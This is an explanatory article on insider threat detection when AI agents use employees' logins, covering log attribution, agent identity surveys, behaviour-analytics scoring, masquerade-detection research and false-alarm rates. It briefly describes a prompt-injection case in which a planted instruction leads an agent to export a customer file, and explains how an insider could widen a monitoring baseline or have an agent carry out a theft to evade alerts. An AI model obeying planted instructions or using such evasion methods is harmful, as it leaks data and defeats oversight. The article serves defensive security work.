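# Insider threat analytics when AI agents act under human credentials

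## Insiders, accounts and the ways an agent comes to act as a person

Insider threat analytics searches the records of an organisation's computer systems for signs that someone with legitimate access is misusing it. The software learns each account's usual activity and flags departures from it. This approach relies on one person using each account, which is no longer a safe assumption now that employees let AI agents work through their logins.

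Suppose a company's customer database logs an export of the full customer file at 02:14 under a sales manager's login. An agent she had built a month earlier to prepare weekly reports was running under the same login that night. The log entry would look the same in each of five cases. The manager may have made the export herself, or told the agent to make it. The agent may have wrongly concluded that a report needed the whole file. It may have read a customer's message in which an attacker had planted an instruction to export everything, a trick known as prompt injection. Or a thief may have copied the agent's key and made the export without involving the manager or the agent.

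### Insider, account, credential, principal, agent

The standard American definitions come from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, and an insider threat as the threat that this person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. The definition therefore includes carelessness, and the agency's examples range from sabotage over a missed promotion to a mistyped email address that sends a sensitive document to a competitor. Many practitioners also count stolen accounts. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) quotes Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust, who sorts insider incidents into malicious, negligent and compromised. On this wider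 definition, an insider threat is any harm that comes through access the organisation granted.

CISA defines an insider as "any person", which excludes software. In September 2026, the agency revised its insider threat guide for the first time since 2020. The new material on AI covers attackers' use of it to deceive employees, as SecureWorld notes. It does not cover agents that hold their own access. Most security chiefs define insider risk more broadly. When the security vendor Trellix surveyed 600 of them at companies with more than 1,000 employees, 78% included AI agents and machine identities in their definition, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*.

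An account is a system's record of one user. It holds a name, a set of permissions and usually a history of activity. A credential is whatever proves to the system that a request comes from that account. It can be a password, an API key (a long secret string that a program sends with each request), an access token, or a browser session in which the user has already logged in. The system checks the credential but generally cannot check who or what presented it.

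A principal is the person or service on whose authority an action happens. The sales manager is the principal for her weekly reports whether she compiles them herself or has the agent do it.

An agent is software in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and tools carry them out. The model reads the task, picks a step such as a database query, reads the result, and picks the next step. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe agents as systems that can make decisions and act "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". Unlike an ordinary script, whose steps a reviewer can read beforehand, an agent takes steps that depend partly on what it reads along the way, including text that strangers wrote.

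### Six routes, and the name each leaves in the log

An agent needs a credential to do anything useful in a company's systems. It can get one in six common ways.

| How the agent gets access | What the system receives | Name in the log |
|---|---|---|
| It holds the person's API key or token | The person's valid key or token | The person |
| It drives the person's logged-in browser or desktop | Clicks and page requests inside the person's session | The person |
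| It runs as a process on the person's machine | Commands from the person's operating-system account | The person, though a log on the machine itself may add the program's name |
| It uses a generic service account | The credential of an account that several programs share | The service account, with no person and no particular agent |
| It carries a delegated token | A token that identifies both the agent and the person it acts for | Both, if the service writes both down |
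| It has its own identity | A credential that belongs to the agent alone | The agent, and the person only if the log has a field for one |

When an agent uses a person's key, session or machine, the result is impersonation, because the system identifies only the person. This can happen without any intent to deceive, and the employee may have set the agent up openly. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) states that an action an agent takes with a person's credential is indistinguishable, in every downstream log, from an action by that person. This is probably slightly overstated for an agent on a laptop, where the operating system can record which program ran. It is much more accurate for the remote service's records, which are often what an investigator has.

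Agents seem to end up with employees' credentials mostly because it is convenient. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) describes data that the vendor Nudge Security collected from its customers' systems. Employees build agents inside project trackers, customer databases and automation tools. Some of these platforms give the agent a bot account, but often the agent uses its builder's API key or OAuth grant, the standing permission a user creates by clicking "allow" when one service asks for access to another. An agent that a sales manager builds this way can reach whatever the manager can. According to Nudge Security, the logs then show the employee rather than the agent.

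Other agents run on a connection that a whole team shares, so the log may show the name of a colleague who had nothing to do with the task.

Two controls that might have revealed these agents also miss them. The agents run on the platform's servers, where monitoring software on company laptops can't see them, and if they have no identity of their own, the system that manages staff logins has no separate entry for them. Their access can also outlast its purpose. An OAuth grant stays in force until someone revokes it, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool, and an agent may keep its access when its creator moves to another job. The thief in the 02:14 case is therefore quite realistic. Markovic recalls that in 2025 attackers stole OAuth tokens that customers had granted to Drift, an AI chat tool, and used them to pull data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce systems.

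An agent can also run under a generic service account, a type of non-human identity that companies used for scripts and scheduled jobs long before agents arrived. Its actions are then logged under that account instead of an employee's, but the log still does not identify the agent. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*, notes that such an agent looks like every other script on the network, and that the company has no separate identity to restrict if the agent tries to access data it should not have. Shutting off the account would also stop every other program that depends on it.

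Some services already keep a fuller record. On the code-hosting site GitHub, an administrator can filter the audit log for the coding agent Copilot. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, each of these entries marks the actor as an AI agent and names the person who initiated the event. If the event came from an agent session, the entry also includes the session's identifier. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that the code history lists Copilot as the author of each change it makes and the person who assigned the task as co-author, with a link to the session log. For an investigator, this is delegation, because the record names both the agent and its principal. If the customer database had worked this way, the 02:14 entry would have named the agent and the manager, and the investigator would have known which session to open.

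Identifying agents in a log is of little use if nobody checks for them. Microsoft has added an agent type and an "Is Agent" filter to the sign-in logs of Entra, its identity service. Agents can sign in with either a user's delegated permissions or their own permissions, so their entries may appear in any of four logs. According to Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic*, customers' existing monitoring rules and alerts do not recognise the new agent types until someone updates them.

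### How common each arrangement is

The most direct figures come from *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a survey published in March 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. The sample was small: 228 IT and security professionals answered online in January. Aembit, which sells identity and access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, so it had an interest in finding a problem.

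The survey asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action:

- 52% said an application or workload identity, meaning one that belongs to a running piece of software
- 43% said a shared or generic service account
- 36% said a dedicated identity for the agent
- 31% said a human user's identity
- 12% were unsure

These add up to 174% because many organisations use several arrangements. The percentages count organisations, so they don't measure the share of agents, or of agent actions, that run under a person's name. A company with one agent on an employee's login and two hundred with their own identities adds as much to the 31% as a company where every agent uses an employee's login. The 31% may well be too low, since respondents can only report arrangements they know about, and the agents in Nudge Security's data are the kind employees build without asking.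 The categories are also coarser than the six routes above. A borrowed key, a borrowed browser session and a process on the employee's laptop would all presumably count as "a human user's identity", and delegated tokens have no category of their own.

Baron also reports how organisations decide what an agent can access. Only 18% said access depends on the agent's own permissions, while 23% said it follows the permissions of the human making the request. These figures are only loosely comparable with the 36% who give agents dedicated identities, because respondents seem to have picked a single answer here. Even so, the comparison suggests that an agent can be logged under its own name while using an employee's permissions.

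Postman, which makes tools for building APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another), found similar results in a much larger survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. Pogorelec reports that about a third of the companies give every agent its own identity, close to the Alliance's 36%. Three in ten have agents sign in with the credentials that their other API clients use, and about four in ten have not worked out how agent credentials should work. Companies that design their APIs before the software around them were more likely to keep an inventory of agents and to give each agent an identity, but 43.2% of them also let agents share ordinary credentials, against 23.0% of other companies. This may be because they run more agents, though Postman's researchers stress that they found only a correlation.

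The Alliance gave most prominence to a different figure, its headline finding that 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish what agents do from what people do. The claim in the body of Baron's report is weaker. There, 32% said they could tell the two apart "very clearly", and the 68% is everybody else, which would include a security team that can usually tell with some effort as well as one that has no idea. The report's own summary and the press release, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), omit the word "very", although at least one news write-up, Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload*, kept it. The figure is good evidence that most organisations cannot confidently tell agents from people, but poor evidence that two thirds are unable to tell them apart.

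In the same survey, 69% of respondents agreed (44% somewhat and 25% strongly) that they can trace an agent's actions back to the underlying context or initiator. The two answers are compatible because tracing starts with an action already known to be an agent's, whereas distinguishing starts with an unlabelled entry, like the one at 02:14. A team could be good at tracing and still not know which entries to trace. The wording of the question also matters. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that in a separate survey by the Alliance, commissioned by the identity company Strata, only 28% could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all environments. "All environments" is a demanding standard, and 28% is close to the 25% who agreed strongly in the Aembit survey.

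Any statistic that divides incidents between people and agents is subject to this uncertainty. In the Trellix survey that Pogorelec covered, companies that had suffered insider incidents attributed 43% of them to carelessness by trusted users, 29% to deliberate abuse by those users and 28% to AI or other autonomous systems. When an agent works under an employee's login, the same incident could be assigned to any of these categories, depending on how thoroughly someone investigated. In the same survey, 79% said AI makes insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate.

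### Person or agent, whose authority, whose fault

An investigator looking at the 02:14 export has to determine whether a person or an agent performed it, on whose authority, and who is at fault. These questions are easy to confuse because, when a human employee used her own password, answering one used to answer most of the others.

Attribution means identifying both who acted and under whose authority. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agent systems, treats as separate questions who requested an action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it and under whose authority. It states that "an agent acting on behalf of a user is not the user" and that the record has to distinguish them. In a similar proposal for NIST, Booth and colleagues say access systems should distinguish agent identities from human ones, tie each agent to specific users, and log each agent's actions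 under its own identity. The authority can remain unknown even when the actor is clear. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses the term "attribution gap" for calls that carry a valid credential but that nobody can connect to a task a human authorised.

Establishing fault requires different evidence from establishing who acted and under whose authority. Suppose the investigator proves that the agent made the export and was acting for the sales manager. She may have ordered the export so that she could take the file to a competitor, or the agent may have obeyed an instruction in a customer's message while she slept. The agent was acting for her in both cases, but only the first is misconduct by her.

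Organisations have not agreed on who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. Baron found that 28% assign responsibility to security or IT, 25% to the developers, and only 6% to the person who set the agent to work, while 15% are unsure.

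## How behaviour analytics decide that an account is acting strangely

Software that learns each account's habits, known as user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), is often what first draws attention to activity such as the 02:14 export. The research firm Gartner coined the name in 2015. "Entity" refers to devices, servers and applications, which get their own baselines. UEBA usually runs alongside fixed rules, such as an alert on any export above a certain size. Companies add it to catch misconduct that the rules' writers didn't anticipate.

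### From a log entry to an alert

The database records the export as one line containing the time, account name, table and number of records. The UEBA system copies that line into a central store, alongside entries from the login service, mail server, file servers and employees' laptops. The sources vary by company. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo et al., 2024) describes the system Google has used against insider threats since 2018, which reads logs of access to documents, database tables and internal web services.

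Next, the software works out whose activity each log entry records. The sales manager appears under a login name in the database, an address on the mail server and an API key in the reporting tool, so the software has to link all three to one staff record. Research systems do a simpler version of this. *Insight-LLM* (2025) presents a detector, tested on simulated company logs, that sorts entries from all sources by user and time, then splits each user's entries into sessions that run from logon to logoff.

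This step introduces the assumption that only one person uses each account. Once the software has matched the account name in the log line to a staff record, it treats the export as something the sales manager did. Google's system builds the assumption into its definitions. An event is a principal interacting with a resource, and Kantchelian and colleagues define principals, more narrowly than usual, as "the set of all unique human identities in the system", so every event has a human author. Later steps can't correct a wrong match, because they work from the staff record and no longer check which key or session reached the database. If an agent made the export, the export still goes into the manager's history, and so into the baseline for her future activity.

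The software then turns the line into features, which are values it can compare. For the export, these might be the hour, the number of records, whether the account had opened this table before, and the network address that received the file. Some features, such as the hour, need special handling. Averaging 23:00 and 01:00 as numbers gives noon, so a sensible system instead counts how often the account is active in each hour of the day.

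For volumes, the simplest score is the z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

The score is (x − μ) / σ, where x is today's value, μ is the account's average and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how much the value normally varies. Suppose the manager's account exports 800 customer records on an average day, with a standard deviation of 400, and the full file holds 6,000. Exporting the full file scores (6,000 − 800) / 400 = 13. Many systems raise an alert at 3. If daily volumes followed a bell curve, an innocent account would score above 3 on about one day in 740. But office work has quiet weeks and busy quarter-ends, so the real false alarm rate is usually higher.

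An account's history is of little use when the employee is new or has just changed jobs, so the software also compares her with her peers. Exporting 6,000 records may be unusual for this manager but routine for sales managers in general. Google's system relies heavily on this kind of comparison. One neural network turns facts about the employee (role, team, projects, meetings) into a list of numbers. Another does the same for the resource, using the set of people who have opened it before. Training pulls the two lists together for accesses that happened and pushes them apart for invented ones, so Google didn't need examples of past attacks. It only had to assume that nearly all the accesses in its logs were harmless. The score is the cosine distance between the two lists, which is large when people like this employee don't normally open resources like this one. The system scores each access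 separately, so it can flag the theft of a single chip design, which a count of daily downloads would miss.

None of these scores considers the order of actions. A sequence model does. One of the methods that Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, tested estimates from an account's history how likely each command is to follow the one before. It then compares two explanations of a new block of commands:

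score = log [ P(commands | someone else) / P(commands | the account's past pattern) ]

The score compares how well the commands fit the account owner's history with how well they fit "someone else", a pattern estimated from all users' commands. At zero, both fit equally well, and a higher score means "someone else" fits better. Suppose an export follows a login once in 1,000 times in the manager's history, while exports make up one in 50 of all users' actions. An export after a login then adds roughly the natural log of 20, or about 3, to the score. A pair of commands that the user had never given before would have probability zero and make the score infinite, so the method blends each estimate with how often the user gives the command overall. Newer detectors replace the table of probabilities with a neural network. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat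 Detection* (2025) uses the architecture behind language models and trains it only on normal behaviour, so that anything it fits badly counts as suspicious.

High scores go to a queue for human analysts. Before they review it, Google's system drops events in which several people with similar colleagues open similar resources at about the same time, on the assumption that these events probably share a business purpose and that an attacker will seldom control several accounts at once. It then groups the remaining events by person, so an analyst reads one case rather than thirty alerts. Google's team set itself a budget of ten audits a day.

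The baseline also has to be updated, since people change projects and habits. In the sequence method above, whenever n new commands arrive, the software multiplies the old counts by 2^(−n/5000) and adds the new ones, so a command from 5,000 commands ago counts half as much as a new one. An intruder's activity could enter the baseline and then look normal, so this method adds a block of commands only if the blocks on either side of it raised no alarm. Another of the tested methods excluded any recent history that contained an alarm, which narrowed its baseline and lowered its alarm threshold until ordinary variation set it off. Two of the methods did better when Schonlau and colleagues turned updating off.

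### Was the owner at the keyboard?

Many of these methods come from research on masquerade detection, which asked whether an account was being used by its owner or by somebody else. The experiment by Schonlau and his co-authors became the standard test. They recorded 15,000 commands from each of about 70 users of Unix, an operating system controlled largely by typed commands. They picked 50 users at random as targets and used the other 20 as masqueraders. Each target's first 5,000 commands served as training data, and the rest of the data came in blocks of 100 commands. A masquerader had a 1% chance of appearing at each new block and, once present, an 80% chance of staying for the next. This produced 40 intrusions, which made up 4.74% of the data. The people running the detectors did not know how many intrusions there were or where they occurred.

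| Method | What it looks for | False alarms | Masquerade blocks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Commands that few other users give | 1.4% | 60.6% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | Unusual steps from one command to the next | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | Unusual patterns over the last ten commands | 3.2% | 50.7% |
| Compression | New commands that compress badly alongside the user's old ones | 5.0% | 65.8% |
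| Sequence-match | Runs of ten commands unlike any in the user's history | 3.7% | 63.2% |
| IPAM | Commands the model failed to predict | 2.7% | 58.9% |

The first four methods were meant to have a 1% false alarm rate, but all of them exceeded it. The Bayes method missed the fewest masqueraders, largely because it raised nearly five times as many false alarms as the uniqueness method. When thresholds were set to give the methods equal false alarm rates, the best ones missed about 70% of masquerade blocks at a 1% rate and about 30% at 5%.

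The test was deliberately hard because the masqueraders were ordinary users doing their own work, and a thief hunting for files would probably look stranger. To protect privacy, the logs held only the names of commands, without their files or options. They also included commands that nobody had typed, because when a user ran a script, the system logged each command inside it under the user's name. So even in this early data, some of what the detectors learned as a person's habits was the work of programs. One masquerader's data contained about 700 commands that repeated *sed*, *ln* and *sh*. The target had used all three before, but never in that order. Methods that looked at order scored the block as more suspicious, while the uniqueness and compression methods scored it as more normal than usual. The repetition suggests a script, though the paper does not say so.

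The next large improvement came from naive Bayes, a simpler method often used to sort text. Maxion and Townsend (2004) applied it in *Masquerade detection augmented with error analysis*, a longer version of work they had presented in 2002. The method estimates how typical each command is of the user compared with other users and multiplies the results together, ignoring order. It caught 61.5% of masquerade blocks at a 1.3% false alarm rate, while Uniqueness had caught 39.4% at nearly the same rate. The paper reports this as a 56% improvement. Naive Bayes also gave encouraging results on sequences of only ten commands, which matters because an intruder can do a lot of damage in a hundred commands.

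Maxion and Townsend also rearranged the same data to test each user against the other 49, and examined individual errors to learn why some users were easy to imitate and others were not. They concluded that a serious flaw in this type of data was holding detection back. The later method with the best combination of error rates listed in *A Survey of Insider Attack Detection Research*, by Ben Salem, Hershkop and Stolfo, still missed a quarter of masquerade blocks, with 1.3% false alarms.

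The same survey separates masqueraders from "traitors", employees who misuse their own access. A masquerader may have the victim's password but is unlikely to know the victim's habits, so the masquerader's activity is likely to deviate from the victim's behavioural profile. A traitor, however, can steal a file while behaving much as usual. Comparing the traitor with peers helps a little, but only if the theft is unusual for the job.

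An employee's agent fits neither category. Ben Salem and Stolfo's *Masquerade Detection Using a Taxonomy-Based Multinomial Modeling Approach in UNIX Systems* describes the nearest case in this literature, in which a user leaves a session open and a co-worker sits down at it. The sales manager's agent also works inside someone else's session, but with her permission. A masquerade detector classifies activity as either the owner's or another person's. Even if it correctly classifies the 02:14 export as not the owner's, that result isn't evidence that anyone did anything wrong.

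### ADAMS and the simulated company

In 2011, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began a $35 million programme called Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS). It widened the search from impostors to account owners who had changed, such as an "innocent insider becoming malicious", a government employee leaking secrets, or a soldier in good mental health becoming homicidal or suicidal. The cases behind it included Nidal Hasan, the army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood, and Chelsea Manning, who gave classified files to WikiLeaks. Both had used their own accounts.

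One ADAMS project, the $9 million PRODIGAL, searched terabytes of emails, text messages and log entries a day and was meant to pass the five most serious threats to counterintelligence analysts. Another team, at the University of Maryland, tested its system partly by looking for vandals and other malicious users on Wikipedia and Slashdot. ADAMS ended in 2014.

Organisations rarely publish records of their insiders, so most academic work relies on the CERT Insider Threat Dataset from Carnegie Mellon University. It simulates a company's logons, emails, web visits, file access and use of removable devices. Release 4.2, one of the most popular, covers 1,000 employees over 17 months. *Insight-LLM* counts 32.8 million activities in it, including 7,316 malicious ones that experts inserted by hand across 70 employees.

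Such simulated data let researchers compare methods on equal terms because the right answer is known for every event, but they are a poor guide to how many false alarms a detector would raise in a real company. The simulation draws normal activity at random from assumed probabilities, and Kantchelian and colleagues argue that real employees are far more varied and unpredictable. Regular behaviour makes the detector's task easier. *Chimera* (2025) points out that designers wrote both the innocent behaviour and the threats, so a high score may partly mean that a model has learned the designers' idea of an insider. *Chimera* proposes having groups of language-model agents act out the company instead, which should produce richer records, though they would still be simulated.

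The number of insiders also limits the CERT data. Seven per cent of the staff in release 4.2 are malicious, presumably far more than in most companies, while release 6.2 has only five insiders. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026), which used two of the CERT sets, warns that five people are too few to support broad claims about a population. It found that language-model detectors ranked an insider's incident days better when they scored behaviour alone, but that details of the employee's profile still influenced their predictions.

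*OrgForge-IT* (2026), which offers a replacement benchmark, adds that the CERT data contain no chat threads, project tickets or code reviews, and no suspicious patterns in the login service. The simulated period ends in 2011, so the data contain no AI agents either, and a detector's score on CERT can't show how it would handle an account that an employee shares with an agent.

### Why most alerts are false

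Suppose a company has 10,000 accounts and one case of misuse a day. Its detector catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts each day. On an average day, it will raise 0.9 genuine alerts and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,999). Of roughly 101 alerts, fewer than 1% are genuine. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

P(misuse | alert) = (0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.009

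The 0.0001 is the base rate, the share of accounts with misuse on a given day. People tend to overlook it and take "90% detection, 1% false alarms" to mean that an alert is probably right. Improving detection barely helps, because even if the detector caught every case, only 1% of alerts would be genuine. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 for half of alerts to be genuine. One misuse a day is a generous assumption. With one a month, about one alert in 3,300 would be genuine.

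Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) set out this problem for computer security. He imagined a small site with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the detector caught both and gave a false alarm on one event in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be genuine. At a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, only 2% would be, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off." He had no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm long before it is wrong that often.

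Axelsson acknowledged that the calculation is less clearly right for masquerades. An impostor who stays for days generates many events, so suspicion can accumulate. The same could be true of an employee who copies files over several weeks. But repeated alerts help less than one might hope, because false alarms also cluster. In the Unix experiment, they often came in long runs for the same user, so a second or third alert on an account was far from independent confirmation of the first.

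Recent detectors also produce mostly false alarms when threats are rare. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested two language models on 381 normal logs and four that showed an insider threat. Both models found all four. Claude Sonnet 3.7 also flagged about 10% of the normal logs, producing about 38 false alarms and a precision (the share of alerts that are genuine) of 9.4%. GPT-4o flagged about 45% of them, and its precision was 2.3%. Newer models may well do better, but the test also made high precision easier to reach, because about 1% of its logs were malicious, a hundred times the base rate in the example above. Even at that rate, a model that labelled every log normal would have been 99% accurate while finding no threats.

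Some widely used measures make a detector look good even when its false alarms far outnumber the real cases it catches, so *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) argues that researchers should judge detectors mainly by precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases caught). *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) used 76,622 account-days from the CERT data, 966 of them malicious. In its most precise configuration, about 22.5% of the flagged days were malicious. A simpler baseline produced only 0.42 false alarms a day but caught almost nobody. CERT is not a real enterprise dataset, although the paper calls it one, so these figures can't replace a test at a working company.

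Google has published the strongest result from a working company. Kantchelian and colleagues report a false positive rate below 0.01% for identifying attackers, about what the 10,000-account example requires, and as low as 0.0003% for single events. On 10 million events a day, 0.0003% means 30 false alerts, while 0.1% would mean 10,000. Google measured these rates itself, using attacks that its testers staged among real activity, and few companies have comparable data or engineers. The researchers acknowledge that such a strict threshold misses more attacks, but they consider it worthwhile because analysts who face thousands of alerts stop reading them.

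Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) say in *Rising From the Ashes* that both rules and learned models still produce far more false positives than analysts can review. They say this is partly because a reviewer has to know the employee's role, her current task and what the data are for to tell misconduct from unusual but legitimate work. They hope that AI agents will take over much of the reading this requires. To judge the 02:14 export, a human or AI reviewer would also need to know that the manager had built an agent a month earlier, which is unlikely to be in her staff record.

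## What happens to a baseline when a person and an agent share it

When an employee starts using an agent through her own login, UEBA software keeps adding everything the account does to one baseline. At first the agent's work is so unlike hers that it sets off alarms. As the software learns from that work, the alarms stop, but by then the account's normal range is wide enough to hide a theft.

### Two patterns in one average

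Suppose a company lawyer opens an average of 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 10. She then sets up an agent to review contracts, and it does the reading instead of her on half of her working days. It opens an average of 400 files on each of those days, with a standard deviation of 100. The monitoring software receives only the account's daily total. If the agent opens 400 files on its first day, the z-score is (400 − 40) / 10 = 36, twelve times a typical alert threshold of 3. The resulting alert is a false alarm, since nobody has done anything wrong.

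The daily totals now follow a mixture distribution, in which each value comes from one of two patterns and nothing in the data says which. If w is the share of days on which the agent does the reading, and the subscripts p and a stand for the person and the agent, the account's mean and variance are:

μ = (1 − w)μₚ + wμₐ

σ² = (1 − w)σₚ² + wσₐ² + w(1 − w)(μₐ − μₚ)²

The first two terms of the variance are a weighted average of the two actors' own variances, and the third comes from the distance between their means. With w = 0.5, the mean is 220 and the variance is 50 + 5,000 + 32,400 = 37,450, which gives a standard deviation of about 194. The distance between the lawyer's mean and the agent's accounts for 87% of the variance, so the baseline would be very wide even if neither of them varied at all.

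Now the lawyer decides to join a competitor and copies 300 files on a day when the agent is idle. This would have scored (300 − 40) / 10 = 26 against her old baseline, but it scores only (300 − 220) / 194 = 0.4 against the shared one. She could open about 800 files, twenty times her usual number, before the score reached 3. The theft also scores closer to zero than an average day of honest work, which scores −0.9 for the lawyer and 0.9 for the agent.

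The change happens quickly. If the baseline covers the last 60 working days, the formulas give roughly these values as agent days accumulate in it:

| Agent days among the last 60 | Mean | Standard deviation | Score of a normal agent day (400 files) | Score of the theft (300 files) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 36 | 26 |
| 1 | 46 | 49 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 58 | 82 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 76 | 113 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
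| 30 | 220 | 194 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Once the baseline includes three agent days, the theft falls below the alarm threshold, but normal agent days still trigger alarms until the baseline includes six. For about a week, the system would flag harmless contract reviews and miss the theft.

Statisticians call this effect masking. NIST's *GRUBBS TEST*, the documentation for a common outlier test, warns that additional outliers can shift the test statistic so much that the test detects none of them. *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* (2016) shows that several outliers limit the possible z-score, and that the limit falls as their number grows. For the lawyer's account, an average agent day can't score above √((1 − w)/w), where w is the agent's share of the days in the baseline. Once that share reaches a tenth, the limit is 3. Even an agent that opened a million files every time it ran would stop raising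 alarms at about the same point.

An attacker can also produce the effect on purpose. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly scoring, describes an attacker who knows that a system updates its threshold and feeds it slightly unusual data until the threshold has moved. An employee planning a theft could do this by giving her agent plenty of harmless reading for a few weeks beforehand. It would be hard to prove afterwards that she assigned the reading for this reason.

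Some obvious fixes still leave one of the two errors. If the software excludes any day that raised an alarm from the baseline, the agent's activity never enters it, and the alarm goes off every other day until an analyst suppresses it, perhaps along with the alert that would have caught the theft. Replacing the mean with the median, which a few extreme values barely move, has the same result as long as the agent works on fewer than half the days. If it works on more than half, the median moves to the agent's pattern and the lawyer's own days start to look unusual. Sharad's *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep*, written for the security company Splunk, describes the same dilemma for teams, which may be overwhelmed by false positives if they hold agents to human standards and may overlook real anomalies if they treat agents as ordinary automation.

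Fixed rules can have this problem too. Sophos, another security company, has a rule more than five years old for detecting malicious commands in PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool. The rule looks for a string-formatting trick that attackers used to lightly disguise their commands. Coding agents now write PowerShell with similar formatting and trigger the rule. Sophos has tightened it to reduce these false positives, which may also have made it easier for a human attacker to evade, depending on what the company changed.

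### What a label restores

If each day carries a label for the actor, the software can keep two baselines and score the day against the right one:

z = (x − μₖ) / σₖ, where k is the actor on that day

The lawyer's 300 files score 26 again, and the agent's normal day scores 0. Both errors disappear.

Without labels, a mixture model fitted to the daily totals would easily find the two clusters, one near 40 files and one near 400. It would also catch a total that suits neither actor, such as 90 files, which is five standard deviations above the lawyer's mean and about three below the agent's. But it would miss a theft the size of the agent's normal workload. The theft of 300 files is only one standard deviation below the agent's mean, so it would look like a slow day for the agent, about 60% as likely as the agent's most typical total.

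The label therefore has to come from evidence other than the file count. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, found a similar limit when trying to detect unapproved agents on a Windows computer. They compared agents with "behavioural twins", the same programs talking to a service that isn't AI. Two rules based on behaviour alone flagged every twin as an agent, while a detector that also considered which service the program contacted flagged none of them. They say their 24 test programs on one workstation are too few to rank detectors, but the failure of the behavioural rules follows from how the twins were built.

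Labelling whole days is also too coarse if the lawyer and the agent both work on the same day. Each daily total then combines their file accesses, with a mean of 440 and a standard deviation of about 100. If the lawyer opens 300 files instead of 40 while the agent opens its usual 400, the total of 700 is 2.6 standard deviations above the mean and raises no alarm. The software would need a label on each file access to tell the two apart.

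Even perfect labels show only whether the person or the agent opened the files. If the lawyer tells her agent to collect the 300 files, the activity will be correctly labeled "agent" and the score will be −1. Separate baselines bring the score back to 26 only when she copies the files herself, so an insider who understands the system has a good reason to have the agent do it.

### Hours, typing rhythm and colleagues

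UEBA software also recognises an account's owner by signals other than file counts, and an agent interferes with most of them, the simplest being working hours. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* (2026), Findlay Whitelaw of the security vendor Exabeam points out that activity at 3 am may be suspicious for an employee but is unremarkable for an agent, which can run around the clock. After the sales manager's account has been active at night for a few weeks, the hour adds almost nothing to the score of the 02:14 export, or to that of a 3 am login by a thief who has her password.

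Location has the same weakness. Many agents run on a vendor's servers, so the account may be active in the office and in a distant data centre at once. Software that treats logins from two places far apart as a sign of a stolen password will raise an alarm. If it learns to accept logins from the data centre, it may also accept a thief who rents a server there.

Some systems also check typing rhythm, the timing between key presses, to confirm that the account's owner is at the keyboard. An agent that calls a database directly presses no keys, and one that drives a browser produces clicks and text at a pace set by its software. If the system learns the agent's patterns as the owner's, it can no longer use typing rhythm to identify her. A system that ignores activity without keystrokes will also miss a thief using a stolen API key.

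An agent also makes comparison with colleagues less reliable, though less obviously, because its activity on one person's account can make theft by another harder to detect. Suppose ten lawyers have the same habits and four of them adopt the agent. Agent days now make up a fifth of the team's account-days, so the team's mean rises to 112 and its standard deviation to about 151. A lawyer who has never used an agent and steals 300 files in a day is only 1.2 standard deviations above the team's mean. Comparison with her own history would still reveal the theft, but a new employee has no history to compare against.

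Splitting the team into agent users and others would fix the arithmetic, but the company would have to know who uses an agent, and it wouldn't know about the agents that employees build without asking. Google's system describes each file partly by the people who have opened it. An agent that searches a whole archive adds its owner to the history of files that nobody in her job normally opens, and the system might then treat it as more normal for her colleagues to open them.

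### What counts as the same agent?

The usual proposal is to give each agent its own baseline. Whitelaw argues for judging whether behaviour is unusual for that particular agent, rather than for a human. For the lawyer's account, separate baselines would work as well as the labels do, since they require the same information. They also require deciding when two runs belong to the same agent, a problem that hardly arises with employees.

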